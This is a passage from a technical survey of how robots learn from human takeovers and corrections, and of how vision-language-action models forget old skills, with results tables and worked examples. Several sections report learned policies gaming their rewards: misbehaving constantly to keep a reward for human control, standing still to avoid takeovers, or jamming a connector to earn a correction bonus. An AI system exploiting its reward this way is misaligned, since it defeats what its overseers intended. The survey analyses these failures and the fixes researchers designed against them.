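In simulation, Luo and colleagues gave the expert two separate parts, a policy for acting and a value function Q_ref for judging. The expert intervened with a probability of about 95% if

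Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, policy's action) + δ,

and about 5% otherwise. The table shows some of the results, with 100 as the score of a competent reference expert. HG-DAgger's column gives the better of the two timing rules tested with it.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 74.3 |
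| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 112.7 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 19.7 |

When the expert was weak, RLIF's policy far outperformed it. On the walker task with a strong expert, copying the expert worked slightly better than RLIF. Intervening at random times removed most of RLIF's advantage with weak experts, which shows that the policy had learned from the experts' decisions about when to intervene.

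This test suits RLIF because a simulated expert can act badly and still judge accurately, whereas a real operator who steers badly may also judge badly. People also tend to react to stalled progress rather than to single actions. In experiments by Teegavarapu and colleagues, where people supervised simulated arms, RLIF learned almost nothing in 8,000 to 12,000 steps.

Luo and colleagues trained a real robot arm under human supervision. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching 100% success in six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success in seven rounds.

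They also prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(G_judge, G_operator) + δε / (1 − γ).

G_operator is the shortfall of the operator's own control, and G_judge is the shortfall of the policy behind her judgement. ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from the actions of these two. For DAgger, the first term is G_operator. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the operator achieves 60, and her judgement corresponds to a policy that would achieve 90. The first term is then 10 for RLIF and 40 for DAgger. These are upper limits, so RLIF may not do better on a particular task, and they hold only if the operator intervenes according to the rule above.

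A robot can also avoid takeovers without doing the task. If it stands still, it earns the maximum reward of 0 for as long as the operator leaves it alone.

### Values for accepted and rejected actions

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, tried rewarding human control instead, with +1 for every step in which the operator was driving. The policy learned to misbehave all the time, because this kept the operator in control and the reward coming. They could not balance this with a reward of −1 for the actions the operator had rejected, because TD learning needs the state that follows each action, and the robot never carried those actions out.

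Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), therefore trains the critic's values directly. The policy keeps proposing actions while the operator drives. For her action a_h and the proposed action a_n, training minimises

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

PVP uses TD learning with a reward of zero to spread its labelled values to steps without takeovers. AIM, the robot-gated method of Cai and colleagues, uses similar labels with the signs reversed to decide when to call for help.

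The main comparison used a driving simulator and real human supervisors. TD3, in the last row, is a standard reinforcement learning method trained on the simulator's reward without human help.

| Method | Steps driven by a human | Total steps | Crashes during training | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |
| PVP without TD learning | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22.0% |
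| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% |

The drop without TD learning shows how much PVP depends on spreading values beyond the takeovers. Adding the simulator's reward to PVP did not improve its success rate, which was 75.5%. PVP's lead over imitation may be smaller elsewhere, since HG-DAgger did much better in the driving tests by Cai and colleagues. The team also repeated the experiments with human supervision fewer times than those without it, and reported each run's best checkpoint.

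Fixing the values at +1 and −1 also matters. In another driving simulator, the team tried a loss that only pushed the two values apart. With nothing to limit them, the values grew, the policy quickly adopted the most extreme human actions, and the success rate fell from 73% to 27%.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, brought the method to real robots as PVP4Real. They added an imitation term, so the policy minimises

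−Q(s, π(s)) − ln π(a_h | s),

with the second term applied only where the operator acted. A wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor from raw colour and depth images, and both it and a four-legged robot learned to follow a person. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about 7 minutes of supervision, and less than 15 minutes in total.

In 20 trials of each kind, the delivery robot succeeded in 100% of straight runs, 85% of passes around fixed obstacles and 90% of passes around a walking person. Behaviour cloning on a similar amount of human data achieved 25%, 50% and 45%. The four-legged robot followed a person through sharp turns in every trial, although nobody had demonstrated them in training. The cloned policy lost the person every time.

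The real-world tests compared the method only with behaviour cloning, so the gains may come from correcting the robot interactively rather than from reinforcement learning. HG-DAgger might have shown many of the same gains. The robot also failed in two of 20 passes around a walking person, which shows why such a robot needs a safety layer outside the policy.

### Corrections alongside a task reward

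*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a method that trains on the outcome of the task and uses corrections to help the robot succeed sooner. A robot exploring at random might never insert a memory card, and so never receive a reward to learn from.

The team first moves the robot by hand controls to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these images then gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The system keeps two stores of data:

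- The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and also receives every correction.
- The reinforcement learning buffer receives everything that happens during training, including the corrections.

Each training batch draws half of its data from each buffer. Corrections therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the running time, but the policy does not have to copy them. It maximises Q plus a term that rewards variety in its actions, which keeps it exploring.

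| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard part | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
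| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Across all the tasks, HIL-SERL had an average success rate of 100%, compared with 49.7% for imitation with about the same amount of human data. HIL-SERL was also 1.8 times as fast on average. Speed improves because rewards are discounted, so a policy that already succeeds can still raise its expected reward by succeeding sooner. Imitation training doesn't reward a policy for moving faster than its teacher.

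One of the tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because nobody could usefully intervene during the stroke. Its rise from 8% to 100% is therefore evidence for reinforcement learning but not for learning from takeovers.

Luo and colleagues advise operators to give specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, particularly early on, because the critic then overestimates values and training becomes unstable. In these interventions, the operator succeeds from situations that the policy can't yet handle, and the critic learns from that success.

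### How a bonus can reward mistakes

Imperfect corrections often still point in a useful direction. Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, therefore adds a small bonus b to the reward for each step in which the operator acts. With an ordinary critic, this bonus can make the policy repeat the mistakes that led to the takeover.

Suppose a connector can be in three states: aligned above the socket, jammed, or inserted. Inserting it earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. From the aligned state, lowering it straight down inserts it, but pushing it at an angle jams it. When it jams, the operator takes over and inserts it in one step. Let γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

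| State and action | Critic without a bonus | One critic with the bonus | Q-OIL's optimistic critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned: lower it straight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aligned: push at an angle | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Jammed: the operator's correction | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Without a bonus, lowering the connector straight is the better choice. With one critic and the bonus, pushing at an angle has the higher value, so the policy learns to jam the connector. Any bonus above about 0.11 reverses the order of the two actions here. The critic receives only the situation and the action, so it gives the correction the same high value whoever performs it.

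The result is worse if the correction merely returns the connector to the aligned state. The policy can then jam it again and free it again. Under the single critic, repeating this forever is worth

γb / (1 − γ²) = 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.4,

more than twice the value of finishing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this by training two critics. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone, with the target

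r + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′),

where b applies only if the operator acted. The bonus raises the value of the correction itself and goes no further back. The policy maximises the optimistic critic's value, plus a weak imitation term on the corrections with a weight of about 0.1.

As takeovers become rarer, corrections make up a smaller share of the stored data, so the bonus has less influence. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the bonus leaves no lasting bias, but in practice this holds only approximately, because each stored correction keeps its full bonus whenever it is sampled for training.

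They showed the failure in a 20 × 20 grid where a robot had to reach a goal with a noisy expert's help. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, they varied b from 0.01 to 0.5. Success stayed stable with two critics and fell at high values of b with one.

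PVP has a similar weakness, since an angled push leads to a situation where the operator's action has a value of 1. Policies trained with PVP still drove well in its tests, so the problem doesn't always ruin a policy.

Q-OIL was tested on a real robot arm, which had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training.

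The team also used Q-OIL to train a residual policy on top of an unchanged VLA for a two-armed robot. The comparison method was the same except for the bonus and the second critic. Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 tests, while the comparison method never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans into a beaker in seven of ten tests, compared with three of ten for the other method. With Q-OIL, the operator controlled the robot for 18.1% of the training steps on the bottle task and 10.7% on the bean task, compared with 25.2% and 23.8% with the other method. The difference in success on the bottle task is large, but each method had only one training run on that task.

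### Labelling actions for a large policy

Large VLAs are easier to train by supervised learning than by directly maximising a critic's value estimates. *π\*0.6* (2025) introduces RECAP, which trains the VLA of the same name by supervised learning and uses a learned value function only to label the data. *ExToken* (2026) summarises RECAP's training objective.

The value function V(s) estimates the future reward from a situation. The *advantage* of an action chunk is how much better things went than this estimate:

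A = reward during the chunk + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, so that V is minus the expected number of steps remaining. If V is −40 before a chunk of 16 steps and −20 after it, then A = −16 − 20 + 40 = 4, and the robot is four steps further along than expected. If V is −30 after the chunk, A is −6.

RECAP turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label I, depending on whether A exceeds a threshold. The policy receives I as an extra input and trains by minimising

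−ln π(a | s) − α ln π(a | I, s),

where α sets the balance between ordinary copying and copying with the label. When the robot works alone, the label is set to "good". TIDE's source labels work in a similar way, but they record who acted, while I records whether the action went better than expected. Poor runs remain useful because the policy learns which actions belong with the "bad" label.

The system can also exaggerate the difference between the two labels when it generates actions. *π\*0.6* cautions that doing this strongly can push the actions to extremes and make the robot behave aggressively.

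### When corrections are a mixture of good and bad

According to *ROVE*, HIL-SERL and RECAP generally assume that the operator's corrections are good. That assumption fails for humanoids because of the hesitant adaptation stage at the start of each takeover. The paper's training method, also called ROVE, therefore uses a value function to evaluate the corrections too.

Its rewards are −1 for an ordinary step, 0 for success and −500 for failure. The last step of the adaptation stage also has a reward of −500, so the value function treats all steps up to that point as leading to failure and only later steps as recovery.

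An ordinary value function estimates the average outcome, which is misleading when good and bad recoveries are mixed. ROVE instead minimises an *expectile loss*, which multiplies the squared error by τ if the outcome is better than the estimate V and by 1 − τ if it is worse. Suppose half the recoveries from a jam end with a total reward of −20 and half with −100. The average is −60, but with τ = 0.9, V is −28, close to the better outcome. A hesitant recovery then counts as worse than expected, even if it succeeds.

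V depends only on the situation, not on the robot's action, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. In one example, a value function trained without such videos overrated a half-erased whiteboard, and one trained with them did not. ROVE then labels the 30% of action chunks with the highest advantage as good and trains the VLA much as RECAP does.

With ROVE, success rose over three rounds of data from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster (30 trials per policy). ROVE had a better average than HG-DAgger, RECAP and a method that imitated only the segments with a high advantage. The team's version of RECAP labelled everything after the adaptation stage as good and trained its value function differently, so the comparison with RECAP doesn't isolate the effect of judging the corrections.

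The results are sensitive to the settings. Calculating advantages over 50 steps instead of 16 reduced success on the whiteboard task from 80% to 65%. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover as well reduced it to 50%, a further loss of three trials out of 20.

*ROVE* also cites *Learning while Deploying*, in which Wang and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to a fleet of robots, starting from stored data and continuing with new experience from the fleet. A fleet encounters rare failures sooner than a single robot does, but if all its robots share a policy, a mistake in the reward affects all of them.

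### Learning without a critic

A team can avoid a critic's failures by imitating only successful runs, as TIDE does. No bonus can then spread to earlier actions, and someone only has to judge whether each run succeeded. But a run's success is weak evidence about its individual actions. In the connector example, the connector ends up inserted whether the policy lowers it straight or jams it and needs a rescue, so both runs enter the training data. A critic with γ = 0.9, by contrast, rates lowering it straight at 1 and jamming it at 0.9.

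Failed runs also contribute nothing to such training. In ROVE's tests, the method that discarded segments with a low advantage did worse on average than ROVE, although both used the same value function for scoring. This suggests that examples of what to avoid are worth keeping.

### Choosing between reinforcement learning and imitation

HIL-SERL is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can reach higher final performance than imitation, because it succeeded every time on tasks where imitation often failed. However, the imitation policies it was compared with were weak on several of these tasks, whereas HG-DAgger, an imitation method, rarely failed on the real tasks in the study by Ai and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't show which method is better.

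The results probably depend heavily on the quality of the corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied this quality in simulation, using correcting policies that on their own succeeded in about half to all of their runs. HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections were perfect. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest corrections.

Reinforcement learning can also be slower. In the tests with people where RLIF learned almost nothing, HIL-SERL's approach failed too, while HG-DAgger learned something useful.

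The reward is another source of error. HIL-SERL's classifiers were usually more than 95% accurate, but they classify many images in each run. If a classifier mislabels 1% of failure images as successes and its errors are independent, a failed run of 100 images has a 63% chance of receiving a false reward. Real errors tend to cluster around particular scenes, and a policy that is falsely rewarded in such a scene will learn to return to it. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples to correct these errors, which adds work to every new task.

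Exploration puts the robot and its surroundings at risk. In the driving tests by Peng and colleagues, PVP crashed 77 times during training and TD3 crashed 1,740 times. But PVP trained for only 40,000 steps, so its crash rate was about 1.9 per 1,000 steps, slightly higher than TD3's rate of about 1.7. Human supervision reduced the total mainly by shortening the training. IWR had fewer crashes than PVP, although people were driving for about 80% of its steps.

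Random exploration also makes the operator's job harder. When the team made PVP's actions partly random, the cars swerved and operators struggled to react in time. Success in the second driving simulator fell from 73% to 20%. HIL-SERL controls its real robot arms through a low-level controller designed to tolerate random actions.

It makes sense for most teams to begin with imitation and see where it stops improving. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra work when the remaining failures come from clumsy corrections or a lack of precision, success is easy to detect, and the robot can fail hundreds of times without breaking anything. Inserting connectors behind a guard meets these conditions well, but handing someone a cup of hot coffee does not, even with an accurate reward, because failed attempts could burn them.

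## Keeping old skills while learning from corrections

Imitation and reinforcement learning both change the policy's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, and the robot uses the same weights for everything it does. Corrections that teach an arm to free jammed connectors may therefore make it worse at sorting cables, even if none of them involved that task. A large loss of old skills is called catastrophic forgetting.

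### How new training erases an old skill

For example, a policy might have a single weight w and move the arm w millimetres sideways for each degree a connector tilts. Wide connectors need 1 mm per degree and narrow ones need 3 mm. Training on wide connectors minimises (w − 1)² and ends at w = 1.

Engineers then train the policy on narrow connectors alone, which minimises (w − 3)². Each training step moves w against the gradient 2(w − 3). With a step size of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 1.4, then 1.72, then 1.98, and after ten steps it is 2.79. The squared error on narrow connectors falls from 4 to 0.05, while the error on wide ones rises from 0 to 3.19. Wide connectors were missing from the data, so they contributed no gradient to pull w back towards 1.

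One weight cannot suit both connectors, but a policy can also forget when it has enough weights to learn both skills. Suppose a second weight v acts only on narrow connectors, so that the arm moves w per degree for wide ones and w + v for narrow ones. The values w = 1 and v = 2 solve both tasks. Starting from w = 1 and v = 0, training on narrow connectors alone minimises (w + v − 3)². The gradient is the same for both weights, so each rises by 1 and the policy ends at w = 2 and v = 1. It now handles narrow connectors perfectly but wide ones badly. If even a small share of the training data shows wide connectors, training leads to w = 1 and v = 2 instead.

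### Why corrections are a hard case

Corrections are few, and engineers often weight them heavily, as in Sirius and TIDE. A large network can fit such a small set in many ways, many of which also change its behavior in situations the corrections don't cover.

Corrections also come mostly from moments when something has gone wrong. If nearly all the new data shows tilted connectors, little of it helps the arm keep its skill with straight ones. And if every correction has the same instruction, "insert the connector", a VLA can fit them all without using the instruction, which it needs to tell its tasks apart.

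Training on very little data can produce a narrow policy. In *ExpReS-VLA*, Syed, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained VLA on 12 demonstrations without any protective measures. It succeeded in 84.7% of trials under the training conditions, but in only 16 of 50 with a different tablecloth or unfamiliar objects. They don't report how the pretrained model performed under those changed conditions before fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much of the poor performance is due to forgetting.

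### Measuring the loss

The usual measure is *backward transfer*, the average change in the scores on old tasks after the policy has learned new ones. If c(j, k) is the score on task j after training on task k, then

backward transfer = average over all tasks j before k of [c(j, k) − c(j, j)].

A negative value means forgetting. For a robot already in use, the natural baseline is its score just before the update, as in this invented example.

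| Task | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cables | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Closing a cover | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Inserting connectors, the corrected task | 70% | 85% | not counted |

Backward transfer is (−30 − 5) / 2 = −17.5 points. Some researchers reverse the sign, and some divide each loss by the task's first score, so the drop from 90% to 60% becomes a 33% loss.

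Backward transfer is hard to interpret without the success rates themselves, because a policy that never learned a task cannot forget it. It also leaves out the corrected task, where the policy can get worse at cases it used to handle well. Suppose connectors arrive straight in 80% of runs and tilted in 20%. Before the update, the arm inserts 95% of the straight ones and 10% of the tilted ones, for an overall success rate of 78%. Afterwards it inserts 88% of the straight ones and 80% of the tilted ones, or 86.4% overall. The overall rate rises even though the arm has become worse at the easy cases, which make up most of its work. The needless recovery motions that Jiang and colleagues counted are a milder form of the same problem.

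Recordings of cable sorting protect that skill, but only recordings of ordinary, successful insertions protect the easy part of inserting connectors. Engineers can detect the loss of that easy part by scoring straight and tilted connectors separately.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

Three studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how badly VLAs forget.

The most alarming results come from real robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a pretrained VLA with about 2.7 billion weights, on five one-armed tasks in sequence, including stacking bowls and folding a towel. They did the same with five two-armed tasks. Each task had 300 or 500 demonstrations, and training could change every weight. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with partial credit. The policy averaged 99 points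 on the first four one-armed tasks just after learning each one, but 18 after learning the fifth, a backward transfer of −81.0. Backward transfer on the two-armed tasks was −68.6.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with suites of ten tasks, to compare two pretrained VLAs, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with three smaller policies that started from random weights. Each policy continued to train on a stored fifth of the data from every earlier task. On average, π0 gained 1.6 points on old tasks and GR00T lost 2.7, while the smaller policies lost between 13 and 25.

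Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, found almost no forgetting even though they stored no old data. They trained a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT on three LIBERO suites with *on-policy* reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from its own current attempts. They also used a *low-rank update*, which restricts how the policy's weights can change. The policy lost 0.3 and 1.0 points on two suites and gained 2.4 on the third. Losses also stayed below 2 points when the team changed the cameras, the lighting, the task order, or the model and simulator.

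The first two studies trained on demonstrations, and the third on the robot's own attempts and a success signal, so none of them used interventions. They show how VLAs forget when they learn whole new tasks, and we have to infer from that what happens after a batch of corrections.

### What explains the difference

Most of the disagreement between the first two studies disappears when their results are compared with and without *replay*, which mixes stored older data into new training.

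| Study | Training | Change on old tasks without replay | Change on old tasks with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Demonstrations, real arms | −81 and −69 points | +1.5 and +1.9 points |
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | Demonstrations, simulation | −56 to −76 points | −8 to +7 points |
| Hu and colleagues | On-policy reinforcement learning, simulation | −1 to +2.4 points | −4.5 to +0.2 points |

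In the first two studies, a pretrained VLA forgets most of its old tasks when it trains only on new demonstrations, but very little when it also trains on some of the old ones, a method called replay. The "surprising resistance" to forgetting in the second study's title refers to the results with replay.

*Simulation or hardware.* Zhu and colleagues attribute the severity of the forgetting to the variety of real-world data, and suspect that simulated benchmarks underestimate it. But forgetting can also be severe in simulation. When Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model, π0.5, on simulated LIBERO tasks without replay, it lost 88% of its original success on earlier tasks (*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*).

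*Pretraining* also cannot be the whole explanation, since π0.5 was pretrained in both studies in which it forgot so much. It does reduce how much replay a policy needs. When Liu, Kim and colleagues cut the stored data to 2% of each task, the pretrained models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies lost roughly 40 to 50. With 0.2%, all of them forgot almost everything. Zhu and colleagues suggest that VLAs may do well on LIBERO because their pretraining data already contained it, but they did not test this.

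Before training, engineers normalise the actions, rescaling them so that typical movements fall within a standard range. If the normal range is ±10 mm for one task and ±50 mm for another, a network output of 0.5 means 5 mm in the first and 25 mm in the second. A policy trained with each task's own scale but run with the first task's scale would move five times too little on the second task. Zhu and colleagues compared three arrangements and got the best results by using the first task's scale for all later tasks. This works only if the first task's range is wide enough for the later ones.

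They also object that the other two studies calculated the scale from all tasks in advance, which a real robot cannot do because it has no data from future tasks. The objection is fair, but the simulated policies still forgot heavily without replay, so a consistent scale isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

The learning method explains why the third study found so little forgetting. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training and kept the low-rank update, forgetting on one suite rose from 0.3 to 78.7 points, a level similar to that in the other two studies. Most corrections reach a policy through supervised training, so the first two studies are a better guide to their effects.

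### How much to replay

At each training step, Zhu and colleagues drew a batch of data from either the new task or the store. The share of batches from the store mattered a lot.

| Share of training from old tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|
| 5% | −21.1 |
| 10% | −8.75 |
| 20% | +1.5 |
| 50% | +8.7 |

When half the training was devoted to old tasks, the policy performed better on them but learned new ones less well. The team chose to devote 20% to old tasks and lengthened training from 4,000 to 5,000 steps per task, so that the new task still received about 4,000. This 25% increase in training time is the main drawback of replay.

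The amount of stored data mattered less. Under the paper's procedure for filling the store, 25 of the 500 demonstrations of each earlier task remained when the fifth one-armed task began. Backward transfer was still +0.25 with only two demonstrations per task, but it fell to −8.95 with one. These results come from one random seed, so small differences between settings may not be reliable.

A replay mixture that works for similar tasks can fail for dissimilar ones. When one-armed and two-armed tasks alternated, 20% replay was not enough to protect the two-armed ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on one-armed tasks suppresses the actions of the idle arm. They raised the replay share to 30% and drew two-armed examples twice as often as one-armed ones. After these changes, the average backward transfer over ten tasks was −2.7. Correcting only one arm of a two-armed robot could cause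 a similar problem.

Replay can also bring a lost skill back. In a test with very little replay, Liu, Kim and colleagues trained the pretrained model π0 on a further task, then retrained it on the previous one, keeping the part of the network that processes images and language as the further task had left it. π0 regained its best earlier score in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy needed between a third and almost twice the original number. π0 had evidently kept much of what it needed, even though its success rate had collapsed. A team that still has the old recordings can therefore repair forgetting in such a model with little retraining, once someone notices the failure.

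### Choosing what to replay

Syed and colleagues select old examples by their similarity to the current scene. Instead of storing each image, which takes 150,528 bytes, they store the output of the VLA's image encoder, which takes 4,096. In each training step, the system retrieves the most similar stored runs, both successes and failures, and trains the policy on some of them along with the new data. The resulting policy succeeded in 49 of the 50 trials with changed surroundings or objects, compared with 16 for the policy fine-tuned without retrieval.

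Syed and colleagues claim that their method makes forgetting "structurally impossible", because the image encoder never changes and the store preserves past runs. That claim is too strong, because the later layers of the network do change and the store holds only 50 successful runs, with new ones replacing the oldest. Of the runs the method retrieves, 89% come from the same task as the current scene. It may therefore protect the easy parts of the current task, but it gives little protection to a task the robot hasn't done for a month. Syed and colleagues do not report backward transfer.

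### Generating the old data

Sometimes the old recordings no longer exist, or the team never had them, as is usual with the data used to pretrain a VLA. Govind and colleagues therefore generate substitutes with a *world-action model*, a policy that predicts future camera images as well as actions. Their method, REGEN, works as follows:

1. The model receives an image from the new task together with the instruction for an old one.
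2. It predicts the next actions and the image that should follow them.
3. The predicted image becomes the next input, and so on until the model predicts that the task is complete.
4. The policy trains on ten of these generated runs per old task, along with the new demonstrations.

In simulation, REGEN reduced forgetting from 83–100% of the original success rate to 18–45%. Replaying real demonstrations kept forgetting below 8%. On a real robot arm with three tasks, forgetting fell from 96.3% to 60.5%, so most of the old skill was still lost. Each of these tests had only ten trials.

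Generated runs can look successful even when their actions would fail. In one simulated test, 83% of the runs appeared to succeed in the generated images, but only 42% succeeded when the team executed the same actions in the simulator. The starting image also causes problems, because a model cannot generate a sensible run of picking up a mug if there is no mug in the new scene.

*RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems and adds a rule for choosing among the generated runs. It keeps the first 16 time steps of 20 demonstrations of each old task and lets the world-action model continue from there, so the right objects are present. A second network then estimates, from the images before and after each chunk, which actions would lead from one to the other. If its estimate differs too much from the generated actions, RIFAR discards the run. With this screening, the share of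 runs that succeed when executed rose from 44.0% to 76.9%.

Training then has two phases. In the first, the policy trains for 500 steps on the new task and the ten most reliable runs of each old one. RIFAR then compares the policy's actions before and after this phase in the same old situations. The difference, or *drift*, is

d = average over the chunk of ‖(old action − new action) / σ‖,

where σ puts the different parts of an action on a common scale. RIFAR ranks each run by the average of its largest fifth of drift values. If the drift is 0.1 in most of a run but 1.0 in the fifth of it where the gripper closes, the ordinary average is only 0.28, while RIFAR's score is 1.0. The policy then trains for 300 more steps, using the ten reliable runs with the highest scores for each old task.

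The table shows forgetting on the LIBERO suite in which RIFAR improved most on REGEN.

| Method | Old time steps kept per task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0 | 99.3% |
| REGEN | 0 | 46.7% |
| RIFAR | 320 | 7.5% |
| Replay of 3 real demonstrations | about 390 | 15.8% |
| Replay of 10 real demonstrations | about 1,300 | 4.9% |
| Replay of 50 real demonstrations | about 6,500 | 4.6% |

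Most of the gain came from choosing the runs well. Forgetting was 43.5% with the stored beginnings but without screening or drift. Adding only screening reduced it to 10.6%, and adding only drift reduced it to 18.2%. On a real arm that learned to move a cube, wipe a board and sweep a table, forgetting was 38.4% without replay, 26.8% with REGEN, 8.8% with RIFAR, and 2.8% with all 50 real demonstrations of each task.

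RIFAR works well with very little stored data, but few teams need to save so much space. Zhu and colleagues' entire dataset of 4,000 demonstrations takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. RIFAR also needs the beginnings of old recordings, so it cannot protect skills learned from pretraining data that a team has never had. Its drift score would be just as useful for choosing among real recordings, including the easy stretches of a corrected task, though Lin and colleagues tested it only on generated recordings.

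### Penalties on important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no old data during new training. After each task, it estimates how important every weight is to that task, and it then penalises changes to the important ones. The training loss becomes

L_new + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F_i(θ_i − θ_i\*)².

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i\* is its value after the old task, and F_i is its importance, estimated from squared gradients on the old data. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

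In the example with two weights, v has no effect on wide connectors, so its importance is zero, while w has positive importance. Training on narrow connectors then leaves w at 1 and moves v to 2, which solves both tasks. With the single-weight policy, the penalty can only produce a compromise. If λF = 2, w ends at 2, halfway between the values that suit the two tasks, and a larger λ would keep it closer to the old task's value.

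Large policies trained on demonstrations appear to behave more like the second case. In Liu, Kim and colleagues' tests, EWC reduced π0's forgetting from 70 to 61 points on one suite and from 56 to 54 on another, and barely changed GR00T's. Govind and colleagues found forgetting of 88% to nearly 100% with EWC. One likely reason is that the penalty treats each weight separately and is accurate only for small changes, whereas learning a new task changes many weights together.

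EWC can also make learning harder. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the policy hardly forgot even without EWC, adding it reduced average success on one suite from 81.2% to 66.1%. EWC also has to store two extra numbers for every weight, or 5.4 billion for a model the size of π0.5. Replaying a few demonstrations needs less storage and has worked much better.

### Low-rank updates and learning from one's own attempts

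A low-rank update, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

B and A are narrow matrices. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 × 32 and A is 32 × 4,096, so together they contain 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. This saves memory and keeps the original matrix available.

A low-rank update does not by itself prevent forgetting. It limits how many directions the weights can move in, but those directions may still matter to old tasks. In the example with two weights, an update that can only raise w and v together has one adjustable number, yet it causes exactly as much forgetting as unrestricted training. Govind and colleagues found that low-rank updates with supervised training lost more than 99% of the original success on all three suites.

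With on-policy reinforcement learning, the low-rank update did matter. Without it, forgetting in Hu and colleagues' policy rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points. With a much larger update of rank 512, forgetting was still only 0.6 points, so the small number of weights was not what protected the old skills. Hu and colleagues point out that unrestricted training changed some layers far more than others, and that its total change was about ten times as large. However, average success in that run ended at 7.3%, far below where it started, so training may simply have broken down.

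Why learning from its own attempts should help a policy remember is the subject of *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Hu and colleagues summarise. Forgetting tends to grow with the distance between the new policy π and the old one π₀, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL = average over the new policy's actions of ln(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)).

Suppose engineers want a policy to back off from a jam 90% of the time and push 10% of the time. If the old policy already backed off 10% of the time, the divergence between the old and new policies is about 1.8. If it backed off only once in 1,000 times, the divergence is about 5.9. Supervised training raises the probability of the demonstrated action even if the old policy rarely chose it. On-policy reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions the policy tries, so it is more likely to find a solution close to its existing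 behaviour, such as pushing more gently.

This is a problem for learning from takeovers, since the operator usually steps in to do something the policy was not going to do. Methods such as HIL-SERL also train on the operator's actions and on older data, so Hu and colleagues' results may not apply to them. Hu and colleagues' method avoids human data but needs about 50,000 practice runs, which would take a single real robot about 35 days at one minute per run.

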